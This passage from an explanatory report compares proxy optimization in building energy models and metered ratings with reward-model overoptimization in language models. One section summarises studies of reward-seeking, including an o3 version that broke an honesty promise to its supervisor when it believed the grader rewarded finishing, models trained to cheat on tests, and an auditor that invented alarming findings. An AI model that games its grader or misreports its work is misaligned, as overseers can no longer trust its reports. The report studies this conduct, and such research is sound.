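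Khabbazi and Kircher propose a correction based on how far the temperature is lowered and how much heat flows through the outside walls per degree. In the two-zone building, lowering the temperature by 1°C for 100 hours would save 4.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. Researchers would not need to estimate the building's energy use under the old controller, but they would need to know what temperature that controller would have kept and how much heat the walls conduct, which can be hard to measure.

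The same problem can enter a controller's training, as the Swiss office shows. Silvestri and colleagues' thermal model let heat flow between the office and the room next door, but the reward counted only the cooling of the office. Letting the office get warmer would push more heat into the next room, and the reward would not count the cooling needed to remove it. Once during the field trial, the occupants opened the door to that room, which was at about 22°C. The office cooled and the policy closed its valve. This was sensible for the office, but the results would not have included any extra cooling next door. Nobody has shown that the policy learned to exploit this omission.

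A meter that covers only the controlled room is therefore a proxy for the building's energy use, even if every reading is correct. Suppose that in the two-zone building, the occupants would accept a room 1°C cooler only if it saved at least 90 watts. A controller rewarded for savings on the first zone's meter would lower the temperature, because that meter would show a saving of 135 watts. The building would save only 45 watts, and the occupants would be worse off. The controller could make this mistake even with a perfect model of the building's physics.

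## Calibration, metered ratings and other checks against real energy use

Once a building has a year of meter readings, analysts can use them to calibrate its energy model. A government or client can also judge the building by its metered energy use instead of the model. Both checks reveal errors that rerunning the model would not. But a calibrated model can still favour the wrong retrofit, and an owner can sometimes improve a metered rating without making the building more efficient.

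### How calibration works

To calibrate a model against the meter, analysts typically work through four steps:

1. They enter what they know about the building, such as its dimensions and equipment, along with the actual weather for the metered period.
2. They run the model and compare its results with the meter readings, month by month or hour by hour.
3. They test which unknown inputs, such as air leakage, have a large effect on the results.
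4. They adjust those inputs, by hand or with a search algorithm, until the error falls below a set limit.

ASHRAE's Guideline 14 provides widely used limits for two kinds of error. Herbinger, Vandenhof and Kummert (2023), in *Building energy model calibration using a surrogate neural network*, give the formulas, which for n readings are usually:

normalized bias = sum of (measured − simulated) / ((n − 1) × average measured value)

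CV(RMSE) = √(sum of (measured − simulated)² / (n − 1)) / average measured value

| Guideline 14 limit | Monthly data | Hourly data |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized bias | ±5% | ±10% |
| CV(RMSE) | 15% | 30% |

The CV(RMSE) is necessary because errors of opposite sign cancel in the bias. Suppose a building uses 140 units in each of six cold months and 60 in each of six warm ones, but the model predicts 120 and 80. The bias is zero because the annual total is right, but the model still fails because its CV(RMSE) is 21%.

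### Different inputs that fit the same bills

A model can pass both tests with the wrong inputs. Suppose a home loses 200 watts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. Two models divide this loss differently between the walls and air leakage:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss through the walls, per degree | 140 W | 60 W |
| Loss through air leakage, per degree | 60 W | 140 W |
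| Saving if insulation halves the wall loss | 35% | 15% |
| Saving if sealing halves the air leakage | 15% | 35% |

If wind has no effect on the leakage, both models predict the same heating use in every hour of the year, so even perfect hourly metering could not show which is right. The two models still lead to different retrofit recommendations.

This can lead to the optimizer's curse. Suppose a programme treats many homes that actually lose 100 watts per degree each way, so either measure would save 25%. Calibration produces model A for half the homes and model B for the rest. If the programme picks the measure with the higher predicted saving in each home, the predicted saving will be 35% but the actual saving will be 25%. If it chose at random instead, the predictions would average 25%, matching the actual saving.

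Herbinger and colleagues explain that energy models usually have too many unknown inputs for the available data, so calibration has no unique solution. One remedy is Bayesian calibration, which gives a range of possible input values with their probabilities. If the programme averaged the savings from models A and B, it would correctly expect 25% from either measure. Measuring the air leakage directly would also show which model is right.

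Better metering helps when one meter combines two energy uses that vary differently over time. Sheppard (2019), in *Addressing the Energy Simulation Performance Gap*, tried to calibrate a model of a six-storey residential building in Vancouver. Its meter combined space heating with hot water and provided no hourly data. Sheppard subtracted an estimate of the hot water use, but the remaining heating use was well above the model's prediction in October and well below it in December. The hot water estimate was probably wrong, so Sheppard could not complete the calibration.

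Calibration is itself an optimization, scored by how closely predictions match metered energy use. In *Improving the Calibration on Building Stock Level method by Comparing objective functions*, van den Brom, Smets and Itard adjusted the standard assumptions for Dutch social housing, including insulation, indoor temperature and boiler efficiency. They tried three scores, and each greatly reduced the gap between predicted and metered gas use. However, with the score that allowed positive and negative errors to cancel, the search produced a wall construction with no thermal resistance, which is impossible. Fitting many homes together should make such results less likely, because a false value then has to fit many different homes. Having inspectors measure some of the inputs should reduce the risk further.

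### Plug loads in 18 design-stage models

For 18 buildings modelled under LEED's Canadian rules, the design-stage models together predicted 36% less energy use than the meters recorded. Researchers then corrected the models as consultants do in practice, by entering the actual weather, adding energy uses that the building code does not regulate, and revising the plug loads, often using data from separate meters. These corrections reduced the shortfall to 7% and the monthly CV(RMSE) from 45% to 24%, which is still above Guideline 14's limit for a single building.

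Revising the plug loads made the largest difference, raising predicted energy use by a median of 15% and a mean of 32%, so a few buildings must have needed very large corrections. Correcting the weather data changed the predictions far less, even when the researchers tried extreme years.

Selection is unlikely to have caused the error in the plug loads, because competing designs for one building normally assume the same plug loads. The remaining 7% could come partly from selection, but also from poor workmanship or badly set controls.

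### Uncertainty in measured savings

As in the Illinois evaluation, even a measured saving depends on a statistical model of what the building would have used without the work. Analysts often fit this model to the weather and energy use of the year before the retrofit. For example, the model for a home might be 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day plus 3 kWh for each degree the outdoor temperature is below 15°C. On a day at 5°C, it predicts 40 kWh. If the meter shows 30 kWh on such a day after the retrofit, the saving is 10 kWh.

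Analysts often add a 95% confidence interval to estimates of energy savings, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, cite an earlier test on real commercial buildings in which the best method's intervals contained the true value only 71% of the time. The researchers assumed that the buildings did not change between the two periods compared, but some may have, which could explain part of the shortfall.

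To remove this doubt, Gondian and Thiery simulated 3,000 French homes over six years without any retrofits. They fitted each method to one year and used it to predict each of the others, which gave 90,000 tests. The best methods produced intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time. Methods that treated each day's error as independent did worse, because errors tend to persist. If guests stay for a week, for instance, consumption is likely to be above the prediction on all seven days. Guideline 14's approximate formula worked well on average but was less reliable when errors persisted strongly.

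The typical error in a year's consumption was about 1.3% when the model included temperature and sunshine, compared with 5.9% without weather correction. An analyst could therefore detect a saving of 15% in a single home, but not one of 1%. Real homes are harder to predict than these simulated ones, which left out window opening and holidays.

Comparisons between homes have a similar problem. *Predicting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Of Building Energy Saving Retrofits* (2026) warns that a statistical model may attribute differences caused by the local climate to a retrofit.

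### Who pays when the meter misses the target

Several kinds of scheme use metered energy to decide whether a building has succeeded:

| Scheme | What it measures | Who bears a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Australian commitment agreement | A year of the landlord's energy use, converted to a star rating | The developer or owner misses the promised rating, but tenants usually pay the energy bill |
| British Design for Performance | A similar rating for offices | Depends on the construction contract and lease |
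| Building performance standard | A building's metered energy or emissions, compared with a legal limit | The owner, through a fine or a compulsory upgrade |
| Pay-for-performance retrofit | Metered use, compared with predicted use without the work | The contractor, through a lower payment |

Australia has the longest-running metered rating scheme, the National Australian Built Environment Rating System (NABERS), which has rated buildings on their actual performance since 1999. Its most successful rating for offices covers the "base building", which includes central heating and cooling, lifts and lobby lighting but not the tenants' lights and computers. The scale runs from zero to six stars. In an all-electric Sydney office, 2.5 stars corresponds to 183 kilowatt-hours per square metre and 5 stars to 86.

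A rating requires a year of data, so developers of new offices had no rating to advertise, while older buildings did. Commitment agreements, introduced in 2002, let developers advertise a target rating if they sign a contract to reach it and commission a simulation and an independent design review. The actual rating is based on metered energy use, after the building has been in use for a year. The current contract (NABERS, 2024) sets a minimum target of 5 stars for office base buildings.

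The simulation has to estimate real use, unlike a compliance calculation. According to a case study by NABERS (2023), teams must model unfavourable conditions, such as different weather and occupancy, and leave a safety margin. This has a similar effect to shrinkage. If a team's past buildings used 10% more energy than predicted, a Sydney design predicted to use 80 would probably use 88 and miss 5 stars, so the team would need a prediction of 78 or less.

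### Success rates and self-selection

The Green Building Council of Australia's *Australia's green buildings performing as promised* (2021) covers 176 offices that had both a NABERS rating and a Green Star certificate, the council's own award. Of those with commitment agreements, 91% met or exceeded their target. Across the whole sample, 88% achieved their modelled rating or came within half a star, compared with 69% in a similar study in 2012.

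Half a star is a generous margin. If the scale is roughly even between 2.5 and 5 stars, a Sydney office modelled at 5 stars but rated 4.5 uses about 22% more energy than a 5-star office. The 91% figure is a stricter measure, but the sample includes only buildings that obtained a rating.

An earlier review shows how much this matters. Bannister (2016), in *Commitment Agreements*, examined all 147 agreements for base buildings up to that time. Of these, 44 had officially met their target, 8 had failed, 36 were overdue and 1 had been terminated. The rest were still in progress. The success rate depends on which projects count:

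| Projects counted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Official successes and failures only | 85% |
| Overdue and terminated projects included | 49% |
| Also updated with Bannister's own enquiries | About 63% |

The 2021 figure may also be higher because the industry had become more skilled. Bannister, whose firm carried out many of the design reviews, writes that 4.5 stars was very ambitious in 2002 but that by 2016 practically any modern design could achieve it. Some buildings with a simulated rating of 4.5 stars later achieved 5 stars.

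Successful projects took an average of 4.2 years from signing to meeting the target. Vacant space delayed some, and others had technical faults. In the early years, design reviewers often had to help repair buildings that had missed their targets after the design team ignored the review. The metered target gave owners a reason to find and fix such faults. Bell and Chapa (2026), in *Closing the performance gap in Australia’s commercial office sector*, list commissioning, tuning, occupants and maintenance among the main influences on performance. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better operation rather than more accurate models.

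None of these figures shows what the same owners would have achieved without an agreement. Bannister found that successful projects tended to have motivated clients, and builders who were contractually required to reach the target. Projects did worse when a planning authority had imposed the agreement, and Bannister considered its terms too weak to enforce. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the success is partly due to committed owners.

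The ratings provide further evidence of self-selection. A 2010 law made energy disclosure compulsory for many large offices that were for sale or lease. According to NABERS (2024), the number of office energy ratings rose from 505 in the year to June 2010 to 1,143 the next year. The share with zero stars doubled from 5% to 11%, and the share with at least 4.5 stars fell from 29% to 23%. The offices that owners had rated voluntarily were evidently better than average.

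The rated offices' average energy intensity fell by 44% between 2011 and 2023, according to the Australian Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water's *Commercial Building Disclosure Program* (2025). But there was no comparison group, and efficient lighting and newer buildings would have reduced the average even without ratings.

### Newer schemes and contracts

Britain adapted the Australian agreements under the name Design for Performance. British developers had long designed for compliance, according to the Better Buildings Partnership's *Commitment Agreements to Design for Performance* (2016). Bannister recommended that British clients hold back part of the builder's payment until the building reaches its target. Without such a clause, a builder can finish the job and leave the owner with a building that misses its target. The trade magazine *Building* (2023) reported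 that metered ratings also create new difficulties for construction contracts and leases.

In its annual report for 2024–25, NABERS (2025) counts 42 new Design for Performance projects and 14 certified office ratings in the British scheme's first year under a new administrator. These numbers show growing interest, but not how many projects met their targets.

Building performance standards avoid some of the self-selection because they apply by law. If a standard covers only buildings above a certain size, researchers can compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. They would still need to check whether owners had changed the recorded floor area to escape the rule.

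Pay-for-performance contracts give contractors a reason to do good work, but also to choose homes with an unusually high baseline. Suppose a household normally uses 100 units a year but used 110 in the year before the retrofit because a relative was staying. When the relative leaves, consumption returns to 100, and the retrofit appears to have saved 9% even if it had no effect. A programme can correct for this regression toward the mean by tracking untreated homes that had similarly high bills.

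### Ways to improve a metered rating

A meter is harder to manipulate than an assessor's inputs, but owners can still influence what it measures.

An office can use less energy by being partly empty, so commitment agreements require at least 75% occupancy during the rated year. Good ratings do not usually seem to come from vacancy. In CBRE's *NABERhood Watch Report 2024* (2024), which covers 514 Australian offices, occupancy was 88% in buildings with 5.5 or 6 stars and 64% in those with fewer than 3.

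The boundary between landlord and tenant is a more serious weakness. If tenants install their own air conditioners in meeting rooms, that energy usually doesn't count towards the base building. Suppose the central system uses 50 units of energy for cooling. Tenants then install small air conditioners that replace 20 of those units but use 25 because they are less efficient. The landlord's meter reading falls to 30, while the building's total rises to 55. The reading is correct but covers too little, as in controller trials that meter only one room. Bannister warns that, in extreme cases, tenants' equipment can replace almost all the central cooling and make a building look efficient when it isn't. Some 5-star base buildings contain 2-star tenancies.

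NABERS also omits comfort. It does not test the quality of the air conditioning and relies on tenants to complain. Bannister considers this workable in Australia, where nearly all offices are fully air-conditioned and tenants expect about 22.5°C. British offices vary more, so low energy use could reflect poor cooling instead of efficient equipment, and Bannister suggests adding a rating for indoor conditions.

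Owners can also raise some ratings by buying certified renewable electricity. In 2023–24, NABERS counted 330 six-star office ratings with such purchases and 137 without them. The purchases may reduce emissions, but they don't change how much energy the building uses. Commitment agreements exclude these purchases from the design estimate.

A developer who misses the target can request a second rating. This allows time for repairs, but it also makes the building more likely to pass by chance. If random variation gives a building a 50% chance of passing each year, two attempts raise the chance of passing at least once to 75%. A developer may also sell the building before the rating is due, and some agreements have lapsed because the new owner did not take over the commitment.

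Lewry (2015), in *Bridging the performance gap*, notes that a rating based on bills does not show how much lower those bills could be. This is true even when the meter readings are accurate. A wasteful office that closes at five may use less energy than an efficient one that stays open until midnight. To tell which is more efficient, an analyst needs a model of each building as well as its meter readings.

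## Experiments on optimizing language models against a learned reward

Developers who train language models have no equivalent of a building's energy meter to check their results against. Measuring how optimizing a reward model affects the true outcome takes a huge number of trustworthy judgements, which would be expensive to collect from people. In 2022, three researchers at OpenAI avoided this expense by using a second model's judgements instead.

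### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set up their experiment in four steps:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model.
2. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one.
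3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. They optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

The study used language models from the GPT-3 family, which dates from 2020 and is far behind current models. The study is now mainly of interest for its method and the shape of its curves.

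Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model wrote n answers to a question and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score, much as a designer picks the best-scoring of n facades. In RL, they trained the model to write answers that score well.

To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

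KL = sum over all answers of P × log(P / Q)

Here P is an answer's probability after optimization and Q is its probability before. If a model used to give two answers equally often and now gives the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, the formula reduces to log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

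With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

RL: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

A score of zero is the original model's average, and α and β depend on the proxy. In both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β, at a height of α² / 4β, and the RL curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

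Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as illustrative values for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers per question. Proxy scores rose roughly in a straight line with d, so the table assumes a proxy score of 1.2 × d:

| Answers per question | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 1.25 |
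| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Between 1,000 and 60,000 answers, the proxy score rises by 0.9 and the gold score falls by 0.09.

At 60,000 answers, the gap between the proxy and gold scores is 2.6. The proxy's steeper slope accounts for 0.6 of this, which Gao and colleagues interpret as regressional Goodhart, the kind that causes disappointment. The β term accounts for the other 2.0 and for the fall in the gold score. They attribute this term mainly to extremal Goodhart, because independent, normally distributed noise would have let the gold score keep rising. In extremal Goodhart, for example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

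Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training labels led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

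One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, the top answer was a muddled description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of only −0.34. With 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

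Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model is an imperfect proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The curves show what happens when one model imitates another, and the fall could be larger or smaller with human judges.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, and developers learn about them only through M comparisons between pairs of answers. If the policy may move at most K nats from the original model, its average improvement has an upper limit:

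gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so moving further from the original model doesn't help unless there are enough comparisons to show which answers are better. Choosing among facades with noisy estimates is a similar problem.

The theory also includes a version of shrinkage. Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that assigns each answer its expected true score given the comparisons. Under this proxy, the average score equals the average outcome for every policy, so optimization causes no disappointment. With ordinary reward models, the two averages may differ.

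To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with newer and larger models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers tried up to 8,192 answers per question and recorded the highest average gold score.

For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so this test could not show which of the two fit better. For larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, the square root of log M fit better. The trend also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

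Either way, extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter. The rule also implies that the permitted divergence should grow with log M, so in best-of-n sampling the number of answers can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues only selected among answers from a fixed model, and they have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or on policies trained with RL.

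### KL penalties

Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = average reward − λ × KL

A larger λ keeps the policy closer to the original model, where the reward model should be more accurate because it was trained on similar answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

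Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors have thick tails. Suppose the chance that an answer from the original model gets a reward above t is 1/t². Two policies could then exploit rare, hugely overrated answers:

| Policy | Increase in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer with a reward above 1,000 once in 100 times | About 10 or more | 0.08 |
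| Gives an answer with a reward above 100,000 once in 10,000 times | About 10 or more | 0.001 |

Both policies otherwise answer like the original model, so almost all of their answers are no better. The second has the smaller divergence, so it would score higher than the first under a stricter penalty. This strategy isn't worthwhile when errors are thin-tailed, because hugely overrated answers are then so unlikely that producing them even occasionally would require a large divergence. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that one reward model overrated. A policy that produced their best example 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of over 13 nats.

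The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They think reward and divergence would more likely grow together in practice, which could still leave room for real improvement. They also note that this particular failure can't occur if the reward has an upper limit.

### Stopping early

Another remedy is to stop optimizing before the true outcome starts to fall, which requires some idea of when that will happen. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts, using small simulated environments such as grids that an agent has to cross. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real AI systems, but it shows that a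 fall is neither rare nor inevitable.

They also derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. The rule requires a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ. A cautious limit means stopping sooner and giving up some possible improvement.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue, without running an experiment, that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate the turning point in advance because nobody can fully describe the difference between what developers want and what they reward. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. The OpenAI curves did predict gold scores well beyond the data used to choose the formula, but only because the researchers already had thousands of gold scores. A developer without such measurements, or a defensible limit on the proxy's error, faces the problem that Maier and colleagues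 describe.

### Better proxies

Developers can also make the proxy harder to exploit, for example by training several reward models, known as an ensemble, and favouring answers that all of them score highly. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 9, 3 and 2, and another answer 6, 6 and 5. Developers using only the first model would choose the first answer, but if they compared each answer's lowest score, they would choose the second. This is similar to the penalty for uncertainty in surrogate models of buildings.

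Aouad and colleagues cite two earlier studies of reward model ensembles. Thomas Coste and colleagues found that ensembles help mitigate overoptimization, and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) but do not eliminate it. An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share, just as comparing energy programs with one another cannot reveal a mistake in all of them.

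Another option is to collect new judgements on the optimized model's answers, retrain the reward model and continue optimizing. Gao and colleagues calculate that k such rounds would add β × d × log k to the gold score under RL, if α and β stayed the same from round to round. They did not test this. By their calculation, retraining would reduce the harmful part of the gap but not the part caused by ordinary noise.

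Comparing outputs sometimes gives a better proxy than scoring each one separately. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first rewarded each investigation separately, either for how concerning its findings were or with a pass-or-fail score. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include models with no hidden behaviours, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

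### Models that reason about their grader

GPT-3 could exploit a flaw in a reward model without any notion of being graded, so Gao and colleagues did not expect their curves to capture adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Newer models can reason about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. A model that acts on what it believes the grader rewards is called a reward-seeker.

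Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that follows the developers' wishes. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed a model's beliefs by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader preferences they had been taught.

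The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one RL run. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

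| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 programming evaluations, which tested harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also tended to choose what the grader preferred more often, though the strength of this trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions simply responded more to any document.

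These versions came from a run without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, because both of the earlier version's rates were well below its rate without them. The researchers found further evidence in another model, gpt-oss-120b. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 points in versions that other people had trained to cheat on tests.

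The effect may not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is openly documented, with published versions from before and after RL. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training, so this result does not refute the findings on o3, but it suggests that RL on checkable tasks is not enough by itself to produce reward-seeking.

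### Why unrewarded traits spread

A trait can become more common in training even if nobody rewards it. If a model's correct answers happen to sound more confident than its wrong ones, rewarding correctness will also make it sound more confident. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation from population genetics, which relates the change in a trait's average to its covariance with success. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small policy with a reward that ignored the trait. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with the quality that earned reward, and declined when it was negatively correlated.

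The same covariance explains why overrated measures become more common in a retrofit programme that ranks them by calculated savings.

How fast a behaviour spreads also depends on how common it is at the start. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) multiplies a behaviour's initial frequency by its average advantage in reward. By this formula, training reinforces a behaviour found in 10% of answers with an advantage of 0.2 as strongly as one found in 40% with an advantage of 0.05. After fitting a single constant on one run, the developers predicted the gains in individual parts of the reward across 318 runs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. They used such predictions to suppress unwanted habits like unnecessary formatting.

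*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make traits spread. One such pressure may be the variety of training tasks. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it is very rare at first.

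If a model trains on a hundred different tasks, a habit that helps in only one of them earns extra reward in 1% of the training. Working out what the grader rewards can earn extra reward in all hundred, so it can overtake the specialized habits from a much lower starting point. This would fit the trend in o3, but the experiments on o3 did not vary how diverse the tasks were, so they do not test the prediction.

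### Comparison with buildings

Both fields select by imperfect scores, but they differ in how hard they search and in what they can measure afterwards:

| | Buildings | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Options searched | A few by hand, thousands by algorithm | Up to 60,000 answers per question in Gao and colleagues' study; RL can change every answer |
| Strength of selection | 1.4 nats for the best of 10 designs, 6.4 for the best of 1,620 | 10 nats for the best of 60,000 answers; RL uses far more |
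| Source of the proxy | Mostly physics, with uncertain inputs | Learned from comparisons |
| Measurement of the true outcome | Metered, but only for the option someone builds | A gold score for every option in experiments; samples of human judgement in practice |
| Outcome falls as the score rises | Not shown by measurement | Shown with a gold model |

The 1,620 designs come from the search for a climate-robust building in Geneva. The figure of 6.4 nats treats them as random draws, but a genetic algorithm proposed them, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. As a rough guide, though, a computer search for a building design can select about as strongly as the best-of-n experiments near the peak of the worked curve, and much more strongly than a team that compares ten designs by hand.

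The number of options matters less if they offer little opportunity to exploit errors in the simulator or reward model. The heating and cooling controllers trained in simulation made hundreds of thousands of decisions, but each one only set something like a valve or a thermostat. A language model, however, can produce almost any text, including kinds absent from the reward model's training data.

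Physics also limits some errors. An energy model that obeys the heat balance cannot predict that insulation will save more heat than the building loses. The score therefore has an upper limit, which rules out the extreme failure in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. But a moderate error about the thing being optimized can still do harm, such as an error in how much sun a larger window lets in when the occupants close the shades. False inputs can also make the model wrong, even if it obeys physics. Surrogate models, and controllers that learn their own thermal models, are closer to reward models. For example, the controller in Indiana learned a thermal model in which sunshine cools the house.

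A building's meter records real energy use, but almost always for a single design, so nobody knows how the rejected designs would have performed. In the language model experiments, by contrast, researchers can score every rejected answer, but they use a gold model whose scores may be wrong.

This difference helps explain why only the language model studies show the true outcome rising and then falling. To detect that pattern, researchers must record the true outcome at several strengths of optimization against the same proxy. The nearest equivalent for buildings is Turner and Frankel's comparison of LEED buildings by the points they earned for modelled savings. Median energy use was lowest in the group with the most points, which is the opposite of overoptimization, though these were different buildings with different owners. No team in the related study of predictions had forecast a saving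 above 50%, so stronger optimization might still have made the outcome worse.

Most of the building evidence resembles disappointment. The Illinois retrofits saved about half the predicted energy, and the Swiss office controller saved 9% rather than the predicted 15%, but both reduced energy use. The Michigan retrofits come closer to harm, because the energy they saved was worth only about half the cost of the work, but the trial does not show that relying less on the model would have produced a better result. Some British premises differ from both cases, because their ratings improved with no recorded building work.

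A few building cases have the structure of overoptimization in the strict sense but lack the measurements to confirm it. The Geneva search chose a window that probably no manufacturer could supply, but nobody built the design or compared it with designs from earlier in the search. The closest real case, which involves a meter rather than a model, is in Australian offices. When tenants install their own air conditioners, the landlord's metered rating can improve while the building as a whole uses more energy. Bannister describes this as an extreme possibility and gives no series of readings that shows it happening.

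## Choosing and validating AI systems in simulation

Robot developers can run every policy they compared in a simulator on the same robot, whereas a building's owner can meter only the design that gets built. The developers' experiments show how often the best policy in simulation is also the best in reality. They also provide evidence on which checks used for buildings would help developers of AI systems.

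### Training on randomized simulators

In 2019, Muratore and colleagues followed their analysis of simulation optimization bias with tests on two physical balancing systems. In one, motors tilt a plate to keep a ball at its centre. In the other, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. The researchers trained policies on simulators with randomly varied properties, such as mass, friction and the delay before a motor responds. They used this rule to decide when to stop:

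1. Train a candidate policy on a sample of simulators.
2. Draw several new samples and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Compare the candidate with each reference policy on that reference policy's own simulators.
4. Stop if the references' average advantage, plus a margin for statistical uncertainty, is below a chosen limit. Otherwise, repeat with more simulators.

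The comparison favours the reference policies because they were trained on the simulators used to test them. On average, the rule therefore overestimates how much the candidate loses by training on a limited sample. This makes the rule conservative, but it also requires a lot of computation, most of which goes into policies that nobody will use.

Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation. On the real systems, where each policy had 40 trials with the ball or 10 with the pole, they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Most policies trained on randomized simulators did transfer, including those from an older method without the stopping rule. The experiments therefore support randomization more than the stopping rule.

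All the policies had more trouble with the real pole, which the researchers attribute to effects missing from the simulators, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. The stopping rule could not have revealed this problem, because it compares policies only in simulation.

A simulator can still be useful when its best policy fails in reality. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trained a robot arm to push a puck. The policy that solved the task in simulation failed in all six real trials. They then used the simulator to train policies that explored different ways of moving the puck, and learned the task from the real data these policies collected. This approach succeeded in all six trials. Exploring requires less precision than solving the task, so the simulator's errors mattered less. Similarly, an energy model that is too inaccurate to choose a retrofit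 might still help decide which measurements to take.

### Measuring agreement with reality

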